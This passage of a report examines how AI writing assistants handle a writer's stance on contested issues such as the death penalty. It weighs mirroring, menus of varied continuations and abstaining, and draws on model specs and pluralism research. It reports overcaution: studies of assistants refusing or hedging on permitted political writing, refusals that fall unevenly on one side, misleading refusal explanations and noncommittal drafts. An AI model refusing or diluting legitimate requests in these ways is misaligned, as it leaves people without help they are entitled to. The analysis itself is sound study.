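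The mistake can then reinforce itself. If a writer in a hurry accepts "remain legal", her draft contains a plain statement of support that appears to be in her own words. Suppose such statements are 18 times as common in supporters' drafts as in opponents'. The odds that she is a supporter rise from 3:1 to 54:1, a probability of about 98 percent, and the assistant starts suggesting arguments for the death penalty. But the new evidence was the assistant's own guess, so it should have counted for much less. A product could allow for this by recording which words the writer typed and which she only accepted.

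If the software sends the model only the last few paragraphs of a long draft, a quotation may arrive without the line that introduced it, and a senator's opinion will look like the writer's.

### A stance taken from a profile

A user profile supplies a stance from outside the draft. Memory features store short notes about a user, such as "volunteers with a group that opposes the death penalty", and add them to the context of later requests.

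A developer can also build the profile into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A separate model for every user would take too much computing power and storage, so Fisher and colleagues suggest LoRA adapters, which personalise only a small part of the model. LoRA leaves each large table of weights, W, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the correction needs only 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. The software would load the writer's B and A when she opens the editor. An adapter trained on her old letters could make abolitionist phrases more likely without any written record of her view.

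Fisher and colleagues consider written instructions for each user easier than adapters but less robust. However, written instructions better support a writer's autonomy because she can read them and, if the product has that option, delete them, while she couldn't interpret the numbers in an adapter.

Both methods at least start from something the writer said or wrote, unlike guesses based on her age, first name or home state. If 600 of 1,000 writers in a state support the death penalty, an assistant that assumes every writer there holds the majority view would write 1,000 supportive letters and misrepresent 400 people. Relying on broad political labels causes similar errors, since some conservatives oppose executions on religious grounds or because they distrust the government.

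Fisher and colleagues add that personalised systems may reinforce users' biases by showing them fewer opposing views. That concern applies even when the profile is accurate.

### What the developers' rules allow

The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Otherwise, the model should approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not infer that someone wants a perspective merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

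The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already permitted arguing a side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including two "user-level" rules: assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that users can override these rules explicitly, while context alone can override only the weaker guidelines. A user therefore has to request an abolitionist letter, not just hint at it in the draft, to override the objective default.

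The October 2026 version also has a new part on context, which covers memory and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several rules that bear on drafting:

- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded itself.
- It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- A preference that it inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.
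- In unclear or sensitive cases it should reveal its assumption or ask.

The second rule would protect the law student if her remark in March was a one-off request. The last rule would have the assistant ask the senator's critic which side she is on. Asking is easy for a chatbot but harder for an autocomplete tool, which has about a second to respond and no obvious place to put a question.

OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may still point out something the user has overlooked, such as that she might regret sending an angry email, but the decision remains hers. For a letter on the death penalty, this suggests putting a caveat beside the draft, where the writer can ignore it, rather than in the letter.

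Under Anthropic's constitution, its model, Claude, should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and should generally not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude also had standing instructions to use neutral terms and avoid persuasive rhetoric. Claude can follow the instruction against persuasive rhetoric and still write persuasive letters only if that instruction applies just to Claude speaking for itself. Under the same instructions, Claude should be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that people who hold it would think the speaker does too. This is also a reasonable standard for a ghostwriter.

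People rarely ask for political advice directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If Claude volunteered opinions on how to vote, nearly everyone who received one would be someone who hadn't asked.

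All these documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Where mirroring stops

The argument for mirroring has limits that follow from its own premises. It protects the writer's opinion, but not the factual claims she makes in support of it. An opponent of the death penalty can argue that the Eighth Amendment forbids executions, but the assistant should not write that the amendment mentions them, because it does not. Similarly, the bar association's rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of fact to a court. Respect for the writer's autonomy supports the same limit, since few people would choose to sign an error they knew about. The assistant can correct the sentence, tell her why and leave her conclusion alone. OpenAI updated the Spec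 in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

An undecided writer has no view to mirror. When a draft contains no clues to the writer's view, Bayes' rule leaves the model's starting probabilities unchanged, so what looks like mirroring is the assistant's default stance, the one its text tends to take when nobody has asked for one. Even a good guess at the view the writer will reach would not be enough. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

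Users sometimes write on behalf of someone else. A press officer who privately opposes the death penalty may have to write her prison department's notice of an execution. The assistant is then writing for the department, and the notice should express the department's position or none. If she has discussed her objections with the assistant, a memory feature could carry them into the draft. KIberblick reports that the Spec includes a comparable case, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The press officer's political views need the same protection, because a loaded phrase such as "state killing" could reveal them to her employer.

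## The case for offering several different continuations

When a writer hasn't indicated a view for the assistant to follow, the assistant can offer several continuations. For example, if she types "The death penalty should" and pauses, a short menu can open under the cursor with "be abolished", "remain legal for the worst murders" and "be left to each state". She can pick one or ignore the menu and keep typing.

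Offering several continuations lets the person who will sign the letter choose which way the text leans. If every continuation leans one way or another, an assistant that shows only one makes that choice for them. Showing several also reduces the need to guess the writer's view. The woman who quoted her senator in order to rebut him would find a continuation that fits her view, even if the model's best guess was that she agreed with him.

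Undecided writers probably gain the most, because they see rival positions before any of them is in the draft. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that weighing several judgements encourages deliberation over spontaneous judgement. A writer who has already made up her mind gains less from a choice of positions, since most of them are useless to her. She may prefer a choice of reasons. Someone who opposes executions on religious grounds could choose between mercy, wrongful convictions and cost, instead of being given a paragraph about cost.

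Offering several continuations gives the writer more to choose from, but not full control over the choice. Like the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed, she can choose only among the ideas the software shows her.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call an AI system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. They distinguish three ways of doing so, and each would produce a different set of continuations.

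Overton pluralism means covering every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The window for a question x is the set of all such answers:

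W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a query x, a set written W(x), either as separate answers or blended into one. A blended answer suits a chatbot explaining a debate, but few people writing to a newspaper want a letter that argues every side. For drafting, the natural form is a menu of separate drafts, one for each reasonable position.

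Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some chosen population would. Suppose 55 percent of that population support the death penalty, 40 percent oppose it and 5 percent hold some other view. A menu of twenty entries would then contain eleven in support, eight opposed and one other. A menu of three cannot match those proportions, so the software would have to draw entries at random with those probabilities, and the 5 percent view would appear in about one menu in seven. The designer must also decide whether the population is the writer's state, her country or the world. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the target is uncertain, because researchers can only estimate it from the people they observe.

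Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting whichever perspective someone asks for. The menu would list perspectives instead of sentences, such as "religious opponent", "supporter who believes in retribution" and "relative of a murder victim", and the assistant would write from the one the writer picks. This amounts to mirroring, except that the writer names the stance. The difficulty is faithfulness, because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, a change in the output does not prove that the output represents the perspective. If the "relative of a murder victim" option always demanded an execution, it would misrepresent relatives who oppose executions.

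The three aims can conflict. A view held by 5 percent of people takes up one entry in a three-entry Overton menu, but only one entry in twenty in a distributional menu. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as most useful for simulating a population, for example when piloting a survey. A writer choosing a position needs to know which positions exist more than how common each is, so the Overton version fits drafting best.

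### Why drawing again often fails

The easiest way to fill a menu is to run the model three times. Suppose 80 percent of its continuations favour abolition, 15 percent favour keeping the death penalty and 5 percent favour neither. The probability that three independent samples all share a stance is

0.80³ + 0.15³ + 0.05³ ≈ 0.516

About 52 percent of menus would therefore offer only one stance, though the different wording of endings such as "be abolished", "end now" and "have no place in a modern democracy" might make this hard to notice. Fewer than 4 percent of menus would contain all three stances, and 61 percent would contain no ending in favour of keeping the death penalty. Drawing more samples helps, but it takes 19 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one ending that supports the death penalty, and 59 to have the same chance of one that favours neither side.

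Some products search for the most likely continuations instead of sampling. The email editor in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), for example, listed the phrases it found in order of likelihood. A list made this way includes a supportive ending only if one ranks near the top.

The 80 percent in the example is invented, but preference training does tend to produce lopsided splits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the cause to the people who rate responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters still scored the more typical wording as more helpful. If training rewards typical wording, then among equally good responses the trained model's probabilities become

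π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here π_ref is the original model's probability and β is the penalty, both from the earlier formula for preference training, and α is how strongly raters prefer typical text. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. With γ at 3, for example, a 60–40 split between two endings becomes 77–23, even if raters think the endings are equally good.

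In an extreme case from *SimpleStrat*, a project on sampling for variety, a model asked to play rock paper scissors answered "rock" 99 times out of 100. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers to opinion questions with that of survey answers from the United States, using a distance that is 0 when the two match. Tuning increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma.

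Those models are old, and collapse is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too much and too little variation in answers as problems. However, *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) found that chatbots showed notably less pluralism than people in their behaviour on capital punishment, the running example, although they scored higher on pluralism of thought.

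### Ways to force variety

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. The table applies the formula from the start of the report to whole stances, as a simplification.

| Temperature | Abolish / keep / neither | All three entries share a stance | No entry for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 52% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 67 / 22 / 11 | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | 59 / 26 / 15 | 23% | 41% |

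Even at a temperature of 2, two menus in five leave out a major side of the debate. Real software applies temperature to each token, so raising it also makes odd words and broken sentences more likely. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared higher temperatures with persona prompting, which asks the model to write as a particular kind of person. In every model tested, book reviews generated with personas covered more of the topics that human reviewers raised. However, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which also used book reviews, found that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety.

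A more direct method is to generate many candidates, label the stance of each and keep one per stance. Google's Smart Reply, which suggests two or three short answers to emails, similarly ensures that they include a positive and a negative one. The method depends on the labels, and stance is hard to label. When a researcher and a model each sorted 20 opinion essays into five levels from strong opposition to strong support, they agreed on 70 percent. SimpleStrat divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each group, which avoids generating many candidates that would be discarded. On questions with many correct answers, it covered up to five times as many of them.

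Another approach is to ask for all the options at once, so that the model writes each one with the others in view. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, also asks the model to state a probability for each response. They reason that a tuned model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range of jokes in its original training text when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting.

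Much of that gain may come from asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, although the method had a clearer lead over lists for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for every answer, or slightly worse. These tests used jokes, poems and factual lists, so they don't show how many political positions the method would add to a menu. Printing the stated probabilities beside the entries would be a mistake, because they roughly reflect how common a phrase was in training text, and a writer could take "80%" next to "be abolished" as a measure of public support or of truth.

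The best evidence on contested questions comes from Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers from 195 New York Times debates and had five leading models answer the same questions. When asked for one essay at a time, the models supported the proposition in 56.1 percent of their essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 49.7 percent of the human essays. When asked for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, the models supported it in 49.6 percent, almost exactly the human figure.

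Asking for variety therefore largely fixed the balance of sides but did less for the range of arguments. A typical model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and roughly 40 to 50 percent of the models' main arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some of those may be good arguments that nobody happened to make, since each debate had only about five contributors, but offering more continuations doesn't necessarily bring them closer to what people think.

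Combining models helps only if each one is also asked to vary its essays. Without that request, the five models' essays mostly made the same arguments. Just 3.4 percent of their representative main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3 percent for people. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, essays from all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Pooling the essays written with the request to vary raised coverage of the human arguments to 73.9 percent. The pool included 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 percent of those made by one person.

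A related method, Modular Pluralism, pairs a base model with smaller models trained on text from different communities, and a further model merges the smaller models' outputs into one response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover several perspectives, which would take less computation to run while someone is typing.

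Ordinary answers leave out many viewpoints. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 Americans judge eight models on 60 questions, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that every viewpoint is represented. According to the benchmark's website, models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral (r = −0.41), but with so few models, a correlation that size could easily be chance.

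The draft can also narrow the range of views a model offers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints when told what the user believed. If a letter opens with a strong line against executions, a model asked for three different endings may return three that favor abolishing the death penalty. A product could avoid this by first generating the positions from the question alone, then fitting them to the writer's sentence.

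### Who fills the menu, and in what order

Even with perfect sampling, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and then polling again to remove those with too little support. The threshold matters a great deal, since a continuation such as "be extended to drug traffickers" might pass at 2 percent but not at 10 percent. Their definition also lets a view qualify on popularity alone, so it could include a widespread belief that courts never convict innocent people unless the designer adds a rule against it. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest showing how much support each answer has, though they note that models express this poorly.

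The designer also decides which positions count as separate views. A menu could list abolition because of wrongful convictions, abolition because of cost, abolition because executions are cruel, and keeping the death penalty. All four are reasonable, but three favor abolition. Listing abolition once and dividing supporters of the death penalty into those who care about retribution, deterrence and victims' families would tilt the menu the other way.

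Letting writers choose the perspectives themselves would take some of this power from the designer. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of designs that show several AI voices at once, warns that people may then invite only the disagreement they find comfortable.

The order of suggestions matters most when writers are in a hurry. In the editor that Buschek and colleagues built, the tab key accepted the first suggestion, while choosing any other took the mouse or the arrow keys. Because the list ran from most to least likely, the model's default stance was the easiest to accept. Suppose 400 of 1,000 writers press tab without reading the rest. If "be abolished" always comes first, all 400 get an abolitionist sentence. If the editor shuffled three suggestions with different stances, each stance would go to about 133 of those writers. This would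 even out the advantage of coming first, as rotating candidates' names does on a ballot, but all 400 would still have a stance they did not choose. Removing the shortcut would protect them better, though everyone would need an extra keystroke.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in drafting is unclear. Buschek and colleagues varied how many suggestions people saw but did not vary the order of the stances.

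The entries also need to be equally well argued. A menu that offers "be abolished, because courts have condemned innocent people" and "remain legal, because many people feel it is right" covers both sides but gives a real argument only for abolition. The paired tests described earlier could catch this if graders compared the entries within a menu. Models may also make every entry too mild. In the New York Times debates, 66.4 percent of the deliberately varied essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 percent of the human ones.

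Automatic ranking can undo the variety in a set of drafts. Many systems generate more candidates than they need and use a scoring model to pick the best. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on essays with common and with unusual main arguments, and all six favoured the common ones. In the model-written essays, the common argument won in 62 to 72 percent of debates. Such a filter would tend to remove the rarer candidates before the writer saw them.

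Offering a menu of reasons has similar problems. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41 percent of the supporting points in the human essays were unique, compared with 9.1 percent for the models and 22.9 percent when the models were asked to vary. People more often named a specific case or a concrete remedy, while models relied on general principles and phrases such as "research indicates". A religious opponent of executions might therefore get three reasons that any other opponent could use in a letter.

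### Reading and interruption

Longer menus take more time to use. Buschek and colleagues had 156 people write emails with no suggestions and with one, three or six at a time. Seeing several phrases helped people find ideas but made writing less efficient, and non-native speakers of English benefited more from the extra suggestions. In an earlier trial, 30 people took more than four seconds on average to select a suggestion and accepted one from only about 15 percent of the lists they were shown. The model was GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, and the emails were about matters such as a birthday and an expiring identity card. Writers would probably accept more suggestions from a better model, but they would still have to read them.

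People in that trial preferred three or four suggestions. Ghosh and colleagues arrive at a similar number from video games, where players typically direct a party of three to five characters. Length matters as much as number, because three complete letters of 300 words each would take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. When offering whole drafts, the assistant would do better to show a one-sentence thesis for each and write out only the one the user picks.

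Offering several continuations can also interrupt the writer. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a system that inferred what kind of help a writer needed and offered several suggestions unprompted. Participants felt better able to express themselves and praised the range of ideas. They also complained about bad timing and a loss of control, although their sense of owning the text did not fall significantly. A person who pauses after "should" may still be working out what she thinks, and three finished opinions could lead her to pick one instead of forming her own. Showing suggestions only on request would avoid this, but people who never asked would not benefit.

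### Experiments with more than one viewpoint

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on writing. The 247 participants each wrote a short argumentative essay and a creative one, spending about five minutes on each. Some had no AI, some had either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had both in different roles. On the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

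Essays improved with either one assistant or two. Different people's ideas were also more alike with one assistant, with an average similarity of 0.748, compared with 0.735 for people writing alone and 0.737 for people with two assistants. These differences are small, and the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The experiment also changed both the number of models and their roles at the same time, so either could explain the result.

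Participants with two assistants were more confident in their ability to write alone than those with one, but they more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful. One participant said the suggestions popping up made them "less sure about my direction". Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed, and their assistants gave feedback instead of rival continuations.

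Evidence on attitudes comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with others, and a chatbot that opposed their view shifted their opinions more than the other two kinds tested. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot adopted a party identity and then either disagreed with a participant from its own party or agreed with one from the other. Breaking the expected pattern reduced polarization, as the title states. Both experiments suggest that meeting an unexpected view can affect people. But a chatbot that argues back requires much more attention than a line in a menu, which a writer can skip in a second.

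Offering several continuations can also add to the pressure on a writer. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents moved people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. They warn that a group whose members agree could push users towards conformity. This risk is a particular concern for menus filled by plain resampling. In the worked example, 52 percent of these menus would show three endings with the same stance, and a writer might mistake the agreement for a consensus, even though all three came from one model.

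None of these experiments compares a balanced menu with a single suggestion while people write about a contested question, and no other experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Ghosh and colleagues call direct comparison with single-voice systems essential. Without that comparison, the claim that a menu protects writers from belief drift is still a reasonable guess.

A proper test would randomly assign people to write about the death penalty with no suggestions, one suggestion favoring abolition, one supporting the death penalty, or a menu of both in random order. It could borrow from *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which some participants saw one argument for each possible answer before they questioned a chatbot. Researchers would need to measure more than each group's average opinion, because people who chose different suggestions could shift in opposite directions, leaving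 the average unchanged while the two camps moved further apart.

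## The case for declining to take a side for the writer

A menu still shows finished opinions to a writer who may not have formed one. When she stops at "The death penalty should", an assistant could instead suggest nothing and let her finish the sentence.

The main argument for abstaining is that suggestions cannot sway a writer who never sees them. Letting writers reject suggestions protects them less, since the people in the Science News account moved towards the assistant's position even when they accepted none.

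Abstaining also leaves the writer to think for herself where it matters most. Much of a letter to the editor about executions, such as the greeting or the title of the article it answers, requires no judgement on the issue, but choosing the word after "should" does. If the assistant offers no suggestion to agree or disagree with, she has to work out her own answer.

An assistant that abstains has to recognise that the question is contested, but it doesn't have to guess the writer's view or decide which views are reasonable.

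### Forms of abstaining

Refusal and avoidance are the two forms that Fisher and colleagues define. Drafting allows at least three more.

| Form | What the writer sees | What she still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message that the assistant won't write about capital punishment | The whole letter |
| Avoidance | A related sentence, such as "The death penalty is a punishment for the most serious crimes" | The argument |
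| Switching off autocomplete | No grey text after "should", with suggestions returning once she changes the subject | The rest of the passage |
| Marked gap | A complete letter with a blank labelled "your view and main reason" | One or two sentences |
| Question first | A request for her position and her main reason, before any draft | An answer |

A refusal is at least clear. If autocomplete just stops offering suggestions, the writer may think the software has crashed. Drafting the letter with a marked gap where the writer states her position saves her the routine work, but the text around the gap can still favour an answer. If the assistant opens the letter with the story of an innocent man on death row, then "be abolished" is the only smooth way to complete "The death penalty should".

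Asking the writer a question is the mildest way to decline, because her answer gives the assistant a stance to mirror. The wording matters too, since "Why do you oppose executions?" assumes that she opposes them. If the assistant asks for her reason as well as her position, she is less likely to sign an argument that isn't hers.

### Detecting a contested question

Fisher and colleagues describe two kinds of detection system, static word lists and trained classifiers. Either kind can check the user's text or the model's output. A word list is fast enough for autocomplete but crude. A list containing "death penalty" and "execution" would block suggestions in an email about the execution of a contract but miss "The state has no business killing anyone."

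A classifier would probably catch that sentence. It gives each text a score, such as the probability that the text concerns a contested question, and the software abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. Existing safety classifiers are of limited help because they struggle to score political bias and to set a threshold for it. Developers can also put an instruction in the model's hidden prompt, but Fisher and colleagues note that such instructions often fail on coded language and implicit bias.

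Even a good classifier of political writing raises many false alarms, because most writing isn't political. Suppose 5.75 percent of texts are political, the share Anthropic found in US conversations, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 546 that are political and 471 that aren't, so 46 percent of its alarms would be false.

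The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the question is contested, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and suggesting has one of pM, so the assistant should abstain when

p > F / (F + M)

In autocomplete, a false alarm means the writer has to type for a few more seconds. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should stay silent whenever p exceeds 10 percent. Mistakenly refusing to write a whole letter does more damage, and if it is as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 50 percent. How bad each error is remains a matter of judgement, but the formula shows why the same product might reasonably stay silent in mid-sentence and still write the letter on request.

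Current models don't abstain consistently on the same question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to models in several languages and with varying amounts of background. Gemini refused 98 percent of the brief German versions but only 13 percent of those with full context. Adding context doesn't make a ballot question less contested, so something other than controversy must be triggering many of these refusals.

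### How often assistants refuse

Refusal rates depend heavily on what the user asks for. When Anthropic tested requests from opposing political sides in 2025, its Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of them, according to eWeek. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored the stances that assistants took in conversation and found that, on abortion, Claude refused 92 percent of the time, Grok 85 percent and GPT 7 percent. On climate change, Claude and GPT almost never refused. An assistant that won't give its own view on abortion may still write a letter for someone else, so Anthropic's figures are probably the better guide to drafting.

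The closest test of drafting in 2026 is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. In March, the Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. It counted a poem without any criticism as a refusal, so its refusal figures include some poems that models wrote but that avoided criticism. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests. Models were generally more reluctant to write flyers than poems.

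There is less evidence on how users react, though Fisher and colleagues say that refusals of harmless requests are particularly frustrating. The Board found that models' explanations for refusing could also mislead. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board did not survey users, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that this confused them.

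### Refusals that fall on one side

An assistant that writes an abolitionist letter but declines to write the opposing one takes a side, even if each decision seems defensible on its own. The overall refusal rate doesn't show whether this is happening. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on mirrored pairs of questions about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1 percent of the questions and Qwen3.5-122B refused 22.2 percent, but GPT-OSS refused one question and answered the other in 3.8 percent of pairs, while Qwen did so in 18 percent.

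In one example from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. The researchers also ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent for even-handedness and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53. The earlier Grok 4 had scored 96 in Anthropic's own test, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

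Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short biography of the user, followed by a survey question. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 percent of the time for conservatives and 3.1 percent for liberals, while Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of the time for conservatives and 16.2 percent for liberals. GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate varied by less than five percentage points on every trait tested.

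Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similarly small spread in outright refusals, but it often gave an overview of the issue instead of the requested rating. It failed to give a usable rating to conservatives 47 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for liberals. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference. All these questions asked for the model's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether conservatives get less help with letters.

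Outside American politics, refusals may divide along different lines. The models the Oversight Board tested refused 34 percent of requests about places that punish criticism of the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 percent of requests about places that don't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 59 and 16 percent, although the Board sent every request from Australia, where those laws don't apply. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused otherwise identical requests more often when they concerned China. Whether a text could lead to collective action affected refusals more than whether it supported or opposed the government, and the models also resisted requests about peaceful pro-government mobilisation.

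### Whether silence is neutral

Even if an assistant refused both sides equally often, the effects might be unequal. Inaction tends to favour the stronger side, and one side may also need more help than the other. Suppose 600 people want to write in support of the death penalty and 400 against it. If a tenth of the supporters and three-tenths of the opponents can't finish a letter without help, refusing everyone leaves 540 letters in support and 280 against. The opponents' share falls from 40 to 34 percent. With different numbers the supporters' share would fall instead, and the balance is preserved only when the same proportion of each side needs help.

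The loss is also greatest for people who find writing difficult, such as those with dyslexia or those working in a second language. They may send nothing if they can't put the argument into words, whereas a confident writer loses only a few minutes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* warns that speakers of minority languages may also have less access to answers, since refusals change with the language of the question.

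Leaving out a conclusion doesn't make the rest of a text neutral. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Yet when memory was on, answers leaned slightly more (0.1 standard deviations) towards the user's own party, apparently because of what they emphasised. The analysis is preliminary, but a letter that leaves its thesis blank could lean in the same way.

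Defenders of abstaining reply that we should compare the writer with one who has no assistant. When the assistant abstains, she keeps the beliefs and words she would have had anyway. This answers the charge that abstaining steers her, but not the complaint about unequal help, because her opponents may be using an assistant that abstains less often.

A better reply is that the assistant should withhold only words that nobody requested. If a writer with dyslexia asks for an abolitionist letter, the assistant should write it, since she has supplied the stance. If she is undecided, it can still ask about her reasons, turn her spoken notes into sentences and correct her spelling. This rule mainly affects autocomplete and undecided writers, whom suggestions are most likely to steer. It doesn't justify refusing to help only one side, so the assistant must apply it equally to both.

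### The noncommittal draft

An assistant can also write a complete letter that leaves out the writer's position. It might open with "The death penalty raises difficult questions on which thoughtful people disagree" and follow with three balanced paragraphs. If the assistant refuses or leaves a blank, the writer can see that something is missing, but this draft looks finished, so she may send it without noticing that her view isn't in it.

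Some models appear to write drafts that take no side fairly often. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral, balanced texts.

Training a model for balance can make it cautious, but it doesn't have to. Phan and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for treating both sides alike learned to hedge and refuse, which is an easy way to be consistent. They then multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing, however balanced it was. Together with separate training for helpfulness, this raised a small model's consistency in tone from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1.

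Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked. They classed 28 of the 55 as lightly influenced, because these people reported generating less than 40 percent of their text and the transcripts supported this. They classed the other 27 as heavy users.

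GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 from heavy users would be.

People were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it decided how much to rely on it. People without a firm opinion may be more likely both to let the assistant do the writing and to end up with a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had the assistant with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without AI, the increase for the whole group would be only about 34 percent. GPT-4o mini is also weak by current standards, and "partly" is a more natural answer about money and happiness than about the death penalty.

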